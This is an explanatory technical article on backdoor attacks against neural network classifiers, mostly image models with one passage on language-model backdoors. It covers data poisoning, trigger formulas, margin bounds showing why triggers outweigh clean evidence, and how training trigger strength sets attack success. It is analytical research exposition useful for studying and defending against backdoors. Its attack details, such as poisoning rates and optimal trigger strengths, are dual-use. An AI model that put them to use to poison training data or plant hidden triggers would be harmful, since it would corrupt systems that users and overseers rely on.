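# How Backdoor Triggers Override Clean Evidence in Neural Networks

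## What a backdoored classifier computes when the trigger appears

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a neural network. The network behaves as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

In a well-known early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of American traffic signs to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The octagon, the red paint and the word STOP were still in the picture, but the sticker outweighed them almost literally,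 because the last step of a classifier is a weighted sum.

### Poisoning and its two measures

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning. They add the trigger to a small share of the training images (the poisoning rate) and label those images as the target class, the class the trigger should produce. An image's true class is its source class. During normal training, the network then learns both the ordinary task and the trigger. In a rarer variant, the clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct.

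*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that around 50 poisoned images, in a training set of about 600,000, were enough to attack face-recognition networks with a success rate above 90%.

A backdoored classifier has to detect the trigger in the same layers it uses for ordinary classification, and the result has to reach the output by the same route. Gu and his co-authors describe an alternative in which a second network detects the trigger and a switch lets it overrule the first. They reject this design because the user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a switch.

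Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines the second only over images from other classes:

$$\text{ASR} = P\big(\hat y(\tilde x) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big),$$

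where $\tilde x$ is the triggered image, $\hat y$ the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $t$ the target. The restriction matters. On a balanced ten-class test, an accurate network would otherwise credit a completely harmless pattern with about 10% success, simply because a tenth of the images belong to the target class anyway.

A good attack makes the network give triggered inputs the attacker's label while preserving its accuracy on clean inputs. *BadNets* tested this on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and trying all 90 pairs of source and target digit. For every pair, at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Most results like these come from small images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found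 that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (thumbnail photographs in ten classes).

### Three trigger formulas

Treat an image as a list $x$ of pixel values. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, give formulas for the three common kinds of trigger:

- Additive: $\tilde x = [x + v]_c$. The attacker adds a faint pattern $v$ to the whole image, and the operation $[\cdot]_c$ clips the result to the allowed pixel range.
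- Patch: $\tilde x = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot u$. The mask $m$ is 1 where the patch $u$ goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
- Blended: $\tilde x = (1-\alpha m)\odot x + \alpha m\odot u$. The pattern $u$ is now partly transparent, with opacity $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

A patch destroys the pixels beneath it and touches nothing else. A blend at $\alpha = 0.1$ over the full picture keeps 90% of every pixel's original value. Either way most of the clean evidence, the features that support the true class, is still in the input. (Some triggers, such as a slight warp of the whole image, have no formula this simple.)

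The opacity $\alpha$ is one measure of trigger strength, which can differ between training and test time. Chen and colleagues blended a pair of sunglasses into 57 poisoned face images at an opacity of 0.2, too faint to spot easily, then attacked with fully opaque sunglasses, again with over 90% success. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on the same distinction. The attacker can freely choose the training strength, but the size of a sticker on a real stop sign limits the test strength.

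### From pixels to logits

A classifier passes the image through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most common function is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit's output therefore has no fixed upper limit.

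The outputs of the last layer before the scores are the penultimate features, written $f(x)$. The digit network in *BadNets* has 512 of them. A final linear layer turns them into one score per class, the logit:

$$g_c(x) = w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c .$$

Here $w_c$ holds one weight per feature for class $c$, and $b_c$ is that class's bias. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{g_c}/\sum_k e^{g_k}$. These probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit changes none of them. The useful quantity is therefore a class's margin, which is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. The predicted class has a positive margin, and all the others have negative ones.

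### The split and the condition for override

Let $\delta = f(\tilde x) - f(x)$ be the change that the trigger makes in the penultimate features. The difference between the target logit and the source logit on the triggered image then falls into two parts:

$$g_t(\tilde x) - g_s(\tilde x) \;=\; \underbrace{g_t(x) - g_s(x)}_{\text{clean part}} \;+\; \underbrace{(w_t - w_s)\cdot\delta}_{\text{trigger contribution}} .$$

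For an image that the network classifies correctly when clean, the clean part is negative, because the source class leads. The target overtakes the source when the trigger contribution exceeds that lead:

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot\delta \;>\; g_s(x) - g_t(x).$$

The target must beat every other class $j$ to become the prediction, so the same inequality must hold with each $j$ in place of $s$. The source class is usually the hardest to beat. The trigger has overridden the clean evidence when the target beats every other class.

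Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write almost the same condition for every rival class, with a required safety margin. They count the difference in biases, $b_t - b_j$, as part of the backdoor's contribution, since poisoned training can raise the target's bias. The condition above keeps this difference in the clean part because the biases also act on clean images. The second term is then exactly what changes when someone adds the trigger.

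The trigger contribution is the sum of $w_t\cdot\delta$, the rise in the target logit (boosting), and $-w_s\cdot\delta$, the fall in the source logit (suppression). A large contribution requires both a large change in the features and output weights that convert this change into a higher target logit relative to the source logit. Training tends to produce both. Wang and his co-authors attribute this to the trigger being the same in every poisoned image, while genuine class features vary.

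### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A classifier has three classes, and a photograph of a dog gives these clean logits: dog 8, cat 5, truck 1. Softmax gives dog about 95%. The network also has one penultimate unit that is silent on clean images and responds to the trigger. Its output weights are +1.5 for truck, −0.5 for dog and −0.3 for cat. Suppose that the trigger changes nothing else. If the unit's activation is $a$, the logits are

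$$\text{truck} = 1 + 1.5a, \qquad \text{dog} = 8 - 0.5a, \qquad \text{cat} = 5 - 0.3a .$$

| Activation | Truck | Dog | Cat | Truck's margin | Truck's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trigger) | 1 | 8 | 5 | −7 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.4 | −3 | 4% |
| 3.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 3.95 | 0 | 48% |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3.8 | 1 | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 5 | 99% |
| 20 | 31 | −2 | −1 | 32 | over 99.9% |

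At an activation of 6, the trigger shifts the scores 12 points in truck's favor by raising truck's score by 9 and lowering dog's by 3. Dog had led by 7, so truck now wins by 5. The dog features still contribute the same 8 points as before.

Each unit of activation closes the gap between truck and dog by 2 points, so truck wins only when the activation exceeds 3.5. (It passes cat earlier, at about 2.2.) Below 3.5, the classifier still predicts dog, even though the trigger is present and the unit is active. If we cap the unit's output at 2 and leave the weights unchanged, even a very strong trigger produces logits of only 4 for truck, 7 for dog and 4.4 for cat, and the classifier predicts dog with a probability of about 89%.

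This arrangement is simplified, but real networks can contain something like it. Gu and his co-authors found groups of units in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) built such a path by editing weights directly. They made chosen units respond to the trigger and then strengthened those units' connections to the target logit.

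The last three rows of the table all count as successes, but their margins differ widely. At activation 4, truck wins by 1 point, less than the 3 points by which dog beat cat on the clean photograph. At activation 20, truck wins by 32. Because any positive margin counts as a success, a high ASR on its own does not show that the target wins by an abnormal amount.

Some experimenters require more than the highest score. Chen and colleagues accepted a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85, which takes a lead of about 1.7 points when two classes are in contention. Truck at activation 4 would fail their test. The threshold is still modest, and only measurement can show whether real backdoors clear it narrowly or by a wide margin.

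### Where the split is only a description

In a linear model, the logits are weighted sums of the pixels, so the gap between the target and source logits splits exactly into a part from the clean image and a part from the trigger. An additive trigger $v$ contributes $(w_t - w_s)\cdot v$, which is the same for every image if no pixels are clipped. A patch's effect varies with the image because the patch also removes the contribution of the pixels it covers.

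In a deep network the equation still holds, since $\delta$ is by definition whatever the trigger changed. But $\delta$ now depends on the image. The smallest model that shows this is the quadratic neuron of Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, a two-class model with a single score $w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$. Adding a trigger $\alpha v$ changes that score by

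$$\alpha\, w\cdot v \;+\; \beta\alpha\,(u\cdot v)(u\cdot x) \;+\; \tfrac{\beta}{2}\alpha^2 (u\cdot v)^2 .$$

The middle term contains the image $x$, so the same trigger changes the output more for some images than for others. The last term grows with the square of the trigger's strength. When $\beta = 0$, both terms vanish and the model is linear again.

A second complication is that the clean part of the split comes from running the network on the picture without the trigger, and those clean features may be missing when the network processes the triggered picture. If the trigger pushes the input to a "floppy ears" unit below zero, the ReLU outputs zero and the dog score falls. The equation counts that drop as part of the trigger's contribution, so it doesn't distinguish clean evidence that was outweighed from clean evidence that never reached the final layer.

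Some authors assume that a trigger leaves the clean features intact. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of object detectors, assumes in one proof that penultimate features equal the clean features plus a separate trigger feature. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) offer some experimental support in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They averaged the feature shift that a patch trigger caused in a CIFAR-10 network, then moved the features of 100 clean images in that direction without showing the network any trigger. The mean probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. This shows that adding the shift to intact clean features is enough to override them, but not that a real trigger leaves those features intact.

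At least in language models, triggers suppress some of the features that are active on clean text. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, and examined the 60 features that shifted the logits most. In three attacks that relabelled the poisoned examples, between 9 and 19 of the 60 were active on normal text but collapsed under the trigger. One had a mean activation in the poisoned model of 13.0 on clean text and 0.0 when the trigger was present.

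If a trigger also erases clean evidence, a repair can stop the attack without restoring the correct answer. Suppose, in the invented example, that the trigger also silences a unit that contributed 4 of dog's 8 points. Capping the trigger unit at 2 now leaves scores of 3 for dog, 4.4 for cat and 4 for truck, so the attack fails but the classifier answers cat instead of dog.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this sort in 33 backdoored vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small tiles. Adding the trigger's average shift to the internal activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class, while subtracting it from triggered images returned only 53.8% to their true class. Part of that shortfall may come from the method, because one average vector cannot match the shift in every image and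 the researchers did not tune the step size. Removing the direction from the weights instead cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, but the networks still classified only 64.7% of triggered images correctly, against 82.0% of clean ones. The researchers attribute at least part of this remaining difference to the trigger's distortion of the picture itself.

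## Why training makes the trigger outweigh clean evidence

A poisoned training image may still show a dog, but the attacker has labelled it "truck". Only the trigger distinguishes it from an ordinary dog picture, so a network that fits both labels must change its prediction from dog to truck when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues give a short proof of this for linear classifiers.

### The 2τ bound

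Suppose that the attacker adds a pattern $v$ to the image without pushing any pixel out of range. Suppose also that training has given every example, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least $\tau > 0$ for its label. A clean image $x_s$ from source class $s$ then satisfies

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s + b_s - b_t \;\ge\; \tau .$$

The poisoned copy $x_s + v$ has the target label $t$, so

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot (x_s + v) + b_t - b_s \;\ge\; \tau .$$

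Adding the two lines cancels the biases and every term containing the image:

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \;\ge\; 2\tau .$$

The left side is the trigger's contribution. The first $\tau$ cancels the source class's lead, and the second puts the target class ahead by the required margin.

The proof holds only if the model fits both the clean original and the poisoned copy. If an attacker collects new photographs and adds only the triggered versions to the training set, the model never trains on the originals. The first inequality is then an assumption, which is reasonable for an accurate classifier but may not hold for every image.

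The proof also requires the poisoned image to have a false label. In a clean-label attack, the image belongs to the target class, so its ordinary features can supply the whole margin without the trigger. Attackers therefore damage those features first, which makes the trigger the easier evidence for the label.

### Beating the clearest poisoned image

The same reasoning gives a stronger result without any assumption about the clean originals. Let $L(x) = g_s(x) - g_t(x)$ be the source class's lead on a clean image. To fit a poisoned image made from $x_i$, the model needs a trigger contribution of at least $L(x_i) + \tau$. In a linear model the contribution is the same for every image, so it has to be enough for the hardest one:

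$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \;\ge\; \max_i L(x_i) + \tau ,$$

where $i$ runs over the poisoned images from class $s$. The $2\tau$ bound is the case in which even the largest lead is only $\tau$.

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the attacker poisons three dog photographs on which dog leads truck by 2, 7 and 12 points, and that $\tau$ is 1. The photographs would individually need contributions of 3, 8 and 13 from the trigger. Because the trigger contributes the same amount to every photograph, it must contribute at least 13. On a new photograph where dog leads by 7, truck now finishes at least 6 points ahead. One unusually clear dog in the poisoned set is enough to make the trigger stronger than it needs to be for most other dogs.

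Training could also satisfy the inequality by shrinking the leads, but the clean dog pictures limit how much it can shrink them. The bound is relative, because doubling every weight and bias doubles the leads, $\tau$ and the trigger contribution together without changing any prediction.

Neither result gives an upper bound on the margins of ordinary classes. The fitting assumption guarantees that dog pictures reach a margin of $\tau$, but some input could give the dog class a margin of $50\tau$. The detector in *MM-BD* assumes that the target class has the largest attainable margin of any class, which has to be checked by measurement because the algebra can't prove it.

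### What carries over to deep networks

Part of the argument holds for any network, linear or not, and for any kind of trigger. If the source class leads by at least $\tau$ on the clean image and the target class leads by at least $\tau$ on the triggered copy, the trigger has shifted the difference between their logits by at least $2\tau$. But in a deep network the trigger's contribution varies with the image, so the contribution needed for the clearest poisoned image is no longer required for the others.

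Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, give a local version of the linear result. Let $h(x) = g_t(x) - g_s(x)$. For a small additive trigger, Taylor's theorem gives

$$h(x_s + v) \;\approx\; h(x_s) + v\cdot\nabla h(x_s).$$

If $h(x_s) < -\tau$ and $h(x_s+v) > \tau$, then, to the accuracy of the approximation,

$$v\cdot\nabla h(x_s) \;>\; 2\tau .$$

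At the clean image, the network's output already changes steeply in the trigger's direction. This holds only if the trigger is small enough that the network behaves almost linearly between the clean and triggered images. A patch that replaces pixels outright may be too large a change for this to hold.

A bigger problem is that a ReLU unit below zero on the clean image has zero slope there, so a dedicated trigger detector that is inactive on clean images would not contribute to the gradient at all. Without the approximation, we can conclude only that the slope reaches $2\tau$ somewhere between $x_s$ and $x_s + v$.

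The quadratic neuron of Seddik and Seddik shows how much a first-order argument can miss. They consider a trigger that points in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes. When a small share $\pi$ of the source class is poisoned at strength $\alpha$, the linear part of the trained model adds a contribution proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the quadratic part adds one proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. An expansion around the average clean image keeps only the first contribution, but the second changes how visible an attack has to be. For the same effect, poisoning a hundredth as many examples requires a trigger ten times stronger in the linear model but only about three times stronger in the quadratic one.

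Even where the bounds hold, they constrain only a single sum. That sum could come from one unit with a huge activation or a thousand units with small ones, and it could come entirely from boosting or entirely from suppression. Other changes to the input can also produce a similar sum. Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers still worked after standard defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance level. Explaining why the output weights come to favour the target class requires a separate argument about gradients.

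### A fixed pattern against varied features

Deep networks rarely fit poisoned photographs by memorising some detail of each one instead of learning the trigger, although the inequalities allow it. The usual explanation is repetition. Birds differ in species, pose and lighting, while the trigger looks the same in every poisoned photograph, so one adjustment to the weights helps the network fit all of them. Wang and colleagues add that the repetition leads the network to overfit, pushing the target logit up and the others down by more than the task needs.

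A toy problem in two dimensions illustrates this. Each of three classes has 500 training points, scattered over many clusters to imitate varied features, and the attacker adds either 10 or 100 poisoned points. The attack succeeds 92% of the time with 10 points and 99% with 100. In both cases the target class reaches an abnormally large margin somewhere in the input space, more obviously so with 100 points. Ten near-identical points affect the peak margin more than 500 varied ones, which is hard to explain by the number of points alone.

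Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn the idea into a calculation. In their model, each image contains one of $K$ equally common class features, and the attacker overwrites a piece of background with a trigger vector $v$. A two-layer network then learns by gradient descent. A given class feature $u$ appears in $n/K$ of the $n$ training images and the trigger in $n_p$ of them, so learning becomes what they call a race. The network learns the trigger first if

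$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^3}{\lVert u\rVert^3} \;\gg\; \frac{n}{n_p K}.$$

With 1% poisoning and 100 different features, the right side is 1, because the trigger is as common as any single feature. With only 10 features, the right side is 10, and the trigger has to be more than about twice as long as a feature vector to compensate for being rarer. More varied classes therefore let the attacker use a weaker trigger.

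Li and Liu prove that in their model the trigger keeps its early lead over the class features. The poisoned images contain the same class features with the opposite label, so strengthening the network's response to a feature lowers the loss on clean images but raises it on poisoned ones. If that response came close to overtaking the response to the trigger, the rising loss on the poisoned images would push it back down. The same conflict produced the $2\tau$ bound. The proof assumes that the trigger is at right angles to every class feature and that poisoned images are a small share of the data.

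In real training runs, networks also learn poisoned images faster than clean ones at first. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the training loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The poisoned loss fell faster for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). The networks learned stronger attacks faster. The poisoned loss fell somewhat more slowly for two attacks that work through the network's internal features rather than a plain pixel pattern.

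But a trigger that is easy to learn is not necessarily hard to outweigh. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* measures how soon the network fits the trigger, not how large the trigger's contribution eventually becomes. By about epoch 20, many clean images had a low loss as well. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) likewise describes the early advantage as transient. Its defence gives the network a shortcut branch that absorbs the trigger first, leaving the deeper branch little to learn from the poisoned images. Without further intervention, the deeper branch eventually memorises the backdoor too.

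Repetition is also an imprecise explanation. Some attacks use a different trigger for every image, though Wang and his co-authors argue that these triggers still resemble one another in the network's internal features. Conversely, a natural class whose members all look alike can behave like a backdoor without an attacker, and a badly unbalanced training set may cause similar overfitting.

In Li and Liu's tests on handwritten digits, the number of times the trigger was repeated did not by itself predict how often the attack succeeded. With 200 poisoned images in a training set of 10,000, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time. With 200 in a training set of 2,000, it succeeded only 69% of the time, although the trigger was five times as common. Clean accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The larger dataset may have made the attack more successful by giving the network more weight updates per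 epoch.

### When the model does not fit the trigger

Everything so far assumes that the trained model fits the poisoned images with a margin. In a linear model that has a price. A weighted sum cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the $2\tau$ bound implies

$$\lVert w_t - w_s\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{2\tau}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A faint trigger requires large weights, and regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, can make them too expensive. (A strong training trigger needs less weight, which is one way to see why Flynn and colleagues find that attack success peaks at a finite training strength.)

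Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested this by gradually raising the importance of the poisoned examples in the training loss. Linear classifiers developed larger weights as they learned the backdoor. In a classifier that separated sevens from ones, the large new weights applied to pixels in the bottom right corner of the image, where the attacker had put the trigger. Heavily regularised models learned the backdoor slowly. With some settings, they stayed accurate on clean images while the attack mostly failed, but larger or more visible triggers narrowed the range of settings that achieved both.

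In their experiments, deep networks could also reach high clean accuracy without learning a reliable backdoor. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 95.9% clean accuracy after 10 epochs of fine-tuning with 5% poisoned data, but the attack worked on only 41.6% of triggered test images. A larger ResNet-50, trained for 50 epochs with 15% poisoned data, reached 98.9% clean accuracy and 95.1% attack success. Network size accounts for part of that difference, since ResNet-50 reached 72.0% attack success with the same 5% poisoning and 10 epochs as ResNet-18.

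Seddik and Seddik's model violates the assumption for a different reason. Its classes overlap, so no setting of the weights can fit every point, and training instead minimises the squared error over the whole population. When the classes are far enough apart for 93% clean accuracy, attack success levels off at about 98.5% as the poisoned share becomes very small, no matter how strong the trigger is. The attack fails on triggered points with unusually strong evidence for their true class, whereas a model that had to fit every poisoned point would have to assign such points to the attacker's class too.

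### The trigger as the strongest feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing intrinsic separates a trigger from a natural feature. Pasting hats onto cat pictures in the training data makes hats work as a trigger for "cat", and a tennis ball can push an ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball" without any poisoning. They propose that a successful trigger stands out by its strength.

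Their definition concerns the effect of one more training example. Let $G_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples containing feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of the training examples contain it. The feature's strength at $k$ is

$$s_\phi(k) = G_\phi(k+1) - G_\phi(k).$$

A model trained without poisoned examples should have a low or negative margin for the attacker's label on triggered images. If the attack succeeds, training with all $p$ poisoned examples makes that margin high. The trigger's strength must therefore be large for at least some $k$ between 0 and $p$. Khaddaj and his co-authors also assume that at a chosen fraction of $p$, the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples. They reason that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger.

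To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They then searched for groups of training images that most strongly supported one another's labels, without using information about which images were poisoned. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining brought accuracy on triggered pictures to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in all eight attacks tested. This is good evidence that triggers stand out among the features in these datasets.

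The strongest-feature argument is weaker evidence about override, because strength here means the benefit of one more example, not the size of the final effect. In one attack with 5% poisoning, the estimated strength was essentially zero even though the attack worked very well. Random halves of the training data already contained so many triggered images that adding more changed nothing. The trigger's strength became visible again only when the researchers shrank the subsets to 30% of the data. Seddik and Seddik also object that the argument, like other earlier theory, does not yield the trade-off between the poisoned share and the trigger's strength.

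The opposite case appears in a clean-label attack with 1.5% poisoning. The estimated effect of the trigger separated poisoned from clean training images almost perfectly, yet the network still classified 75.6% of triggered test images correctly, against 86.9% of clean ones. Li and Liu's distinction between triggers and ordinary spurious features, such as a background that happens to accompany one class, gives a reason to expect such cases. A spurious feature normally appears alongside a correct label, so the network can use it without weighing it against the real evidence, as it must when a poisoned training image has been relabelled.

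## How trigger strength during training sets the learned response

Chen and colleagues trained face-recognition networks on images with faint sunglasses and attacked them with opaque ones. Flynn and colleagues show that the reverse, training with a bold trigger and attacking with a weaker one, can backfire. An attacker who can only put a small sticker on a real sign might try this so that the network learns the trigger thoroughly. In the models they analyse, raising the training strength past a certain point weakens the response to a trigger of fixed test strength and makes the model more accurate on clean inputs.

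### Two Gaussian clouds

Each example in the model is a list $x$ of $p$ numbers with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The two classes are equally common and form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker takes a fraction $\phi$ of the whole training set, all from the $-1$ class, adds $\alpha v$ to each example and relabels it $+1$. The direction $v$ has length 1, so $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength during training.

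The learner then looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i\, w\cdot x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where $L$ is a convex loss, such as the logistic loss or the squared loss $\tfrac12(1-t)^2$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The single score $w\cdot x$ corresponds to the target logit minus the source logit. Two numbers summarise the trained model: the trigger alignment $h_v = w\cdot v$ and the clean alignment $h_\mu = w\cdot\mu$. At test time the attacker adds $\alpha_{\text{test}}v$, and the attack success rate is

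$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores. The numerator is the trigger contribution minus the source class's average lead. When it is positive, the trigger overrides the clean evidence on more than half of the source examples.

Flynn and colleagues let $p$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\kappa = p/n$, which statisticians call the proportional regime. Classical statistics usually keeps $p$ fixed as $n$ grows, so the learner eventually finds the ideal weights. In the proportional regime, the random errors in the weights never average out, but their total effect becomes predictable. This regime is more realistic for small images. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use 3,072 pixel values and about 9,600 training images, a ratio of 0.32.

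The main results also assume that the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the difference between the classes. Almost any random direction in a high-dimensional space meets this condition, and a small corner patch overlaps little with the difference between the average airplane image and the average car image.

### The peak

For the squared loss, the trigger alignment has a simple formula, up to an error that vanishes as $p$ and $n$ grow:

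$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}.$$

The constants are easiest to read when the trigger and the class difference each lie along a principal axis of the clouds:

$$A = k\phi g\,\big(1+2k(1-\phi)m\big),\qquad B = 1+km,\qquad C = k\phi g\,\big(1+k(1-\phi)m\big),$$

$$m = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lambda + k s_\mu^2},\qquad g = \frac{1}{\lambda + k s_v^2}.$$

Here $s_\mu^2$ and $s_v^2$ are the variances of the clean data along the class difference and along the trigger. The number $k$, between 0 and 1, corrects for the limited sample and does not depend on $\alpha$.

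Differentiating gives

$$h_v'(\alpha) = \frac{A\,(B - C\alpha^2)}{(B + C\alpha^2)^2},$$

which is positive up to $\alpha^\star = \sqrt{B/C}$ and negative beyond it. The alignment at the peak is $A/(2\sqrt{BC})$. Well below the peak, the alignment grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Far above it, the alignment falls roughly as $A/(C\alpha)$. The top of the curve is fairly flat: training at half or at twice the best strength keeps 80% of the peak alignment, while training at ten times the best strength keeps only about 20%.

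On the rising side of the curve, the trigger is still so faint that regularisation makes it expensive to learn.

The fall occurs because the squared loss is lowest when every example scores 1 for its label. A poisoned example scores $\alpha h_v - h_\mu$ on average, and the formulas give $\alpha h_v \to 1 + h_\mu$ as $\alpha$ grows, which is just enough to cancel the clean evidence and reach a score of 1. A stronger training trigger needs a smaller weight $h_v$ to reach that score, so a test trigger of fixed strength then adds less to the score.

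The settings of one of the paper's synthetic experiments make this concrete: 300 dimensions, 5,000 examples, 20% poisoning, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$, and variances of 2 along the class difference and 0.2 along the trigger. Suppose that the attacker's test strength is 2. The formulas then give:

| Training strength | Trigger alignment | Average score of poisoned examples | ASR at test strength 2 | Clean accuracy |
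|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 67% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 85% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 89% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 77% | 73.4% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 56% | 74.3% |

As trigger strength during training increases from 2 to 8, the model fits the poisoned examples more closely, but attack success drops from 89% to 56%. Low training loss on poisoned data is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will respond to a weaker trigger.

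The best training strength scales roughly as $1/\sqrt{\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the poisoned fraction, so an attacker with fewer poisoned examples should use a stronger trigger in them. Adding poisoned examples raises the trigger alignment when $\alpha$ is small but lowers it when $\alpha$ is large. At large $\alpha$, the model already fits the trigger, and the extra examples mainly reduce the clean alignment, which leaves less clean evidence for the trigger to cancel.

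### Losses that never level off

Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger alignment also peaks at a finite training strength under the logistic loss, which always falls a little further when a score rises. The squared loss's penalty on scores above 1 therefore can't be the only cause of the decline.

The slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as an example's margin grows, so poisoned examples that the model already classifies confidently hardly affect the weights. As a result, their average margin grows no faster than $\log\alpha$, and the trigger alignment is at most of order $\log\alpha/\alpha$. The alignment is zero without a trigger, positive at moderate strengths and close to zero at very large ones, so it peaks at some intermediate strength. Unlike the squared-loss result, this argument gives no formula for the peak and does not rule out several local peaks.

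The argument is even shorter with unlimited data. Adding $v/\sqrt{\alpha}$ to the best weights for the clean examples alone raises the score of a poisoned example by about $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so its loss goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows, while the regularisation penalty rises by only $\lambda/(2\alpha)$. The model can thus fit an extremely strong trigger with almost no added penalty, and the best weights on the poisoned data converge to the clean ones. Such a model still classifies the training triggers as the attacker wants, but a trigger of ordinary strength barely affects it.

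### Why clean accuracy rises

At $\alpha = 0$, the poisoned examples are mislabelled members of the source class, and training on them moves the weights away from the true class difference. A stronger trigger makes the poisoned examples easier to separate from clean ones, so this effect weakens. For the squared loss, the clean alignment $h_\mu$ increases monotonically with $\alpha$.

A larger $h_\mu$ does not by itself mean better predictions, since scaling up all the weights also raises it. Clean accuracy is $\Phi(h_\mu/\sigma)$, where

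$$\sigma^2 = \frac{s_\mu^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\,h_\mu^2 + s_v^2h_v^2 + \zeta .$$

The last term, $\zeta$, is a noise floor that comes from random errors in the weights and scales with $\kappa$. It vanishes with unlimited data. If the trigger term is also negligible, $h_\mu$ cancels out and accuracy is $\Phi(\lVert\mu\rVert/s_\mu)$ at any training strength. With limited data, a larger clean alignment improves accuracy because it is larger relative to the noise.

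For logistic regression with the class means and covariance of two CIFAR-10 classes, the noise floor accounts for 19.7% of $\sigma^2$, the clean class difference for 79.9%, and everything involving the trigger for less than 0.5%. These shares are best read as approximate, because the paper gives the poisoned fraction for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

The step from alignment to accuracy depends on that trigger term being small. In the synthetic example above, with 20% poisoning, it isn't quite small enough, so accuracy falls from 72.2% to 71.8% as the training strength rises from 0.5 to 1, before starting to climb.

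### Directions in which clean data barely vary

Any weight along the trigger direction also acts on clean inputs. The more clean inputs vary in that direction, the more noise the weight adds to their scores, so training keeps the weight small when they vary a lot.

The variance $s_v^2$ appears in the formula only inside $g$. Both $A$ and $C$ are proportional to $g$ and $B$ does not contain it, so the alignment increases with $g$ at every training strength. For the squared loss, the best trigger of a given size therefore points along the axis of least variance. The peak alignment is proportional to $\sqrt{g}$ and the best training strength to $1/\sqrt{g}$. In the synthetic example, raising the variance along the trigger from 0.2 to 1.8 cuts the peak alignment from 0.32 to 0.18 and raises the best training strength from about 2.0 to 3.5. When Flynn and colleagues fitted models to simulated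 data at a training strength of 4, with eight repetitions, the measured alignments agreed with the formula.

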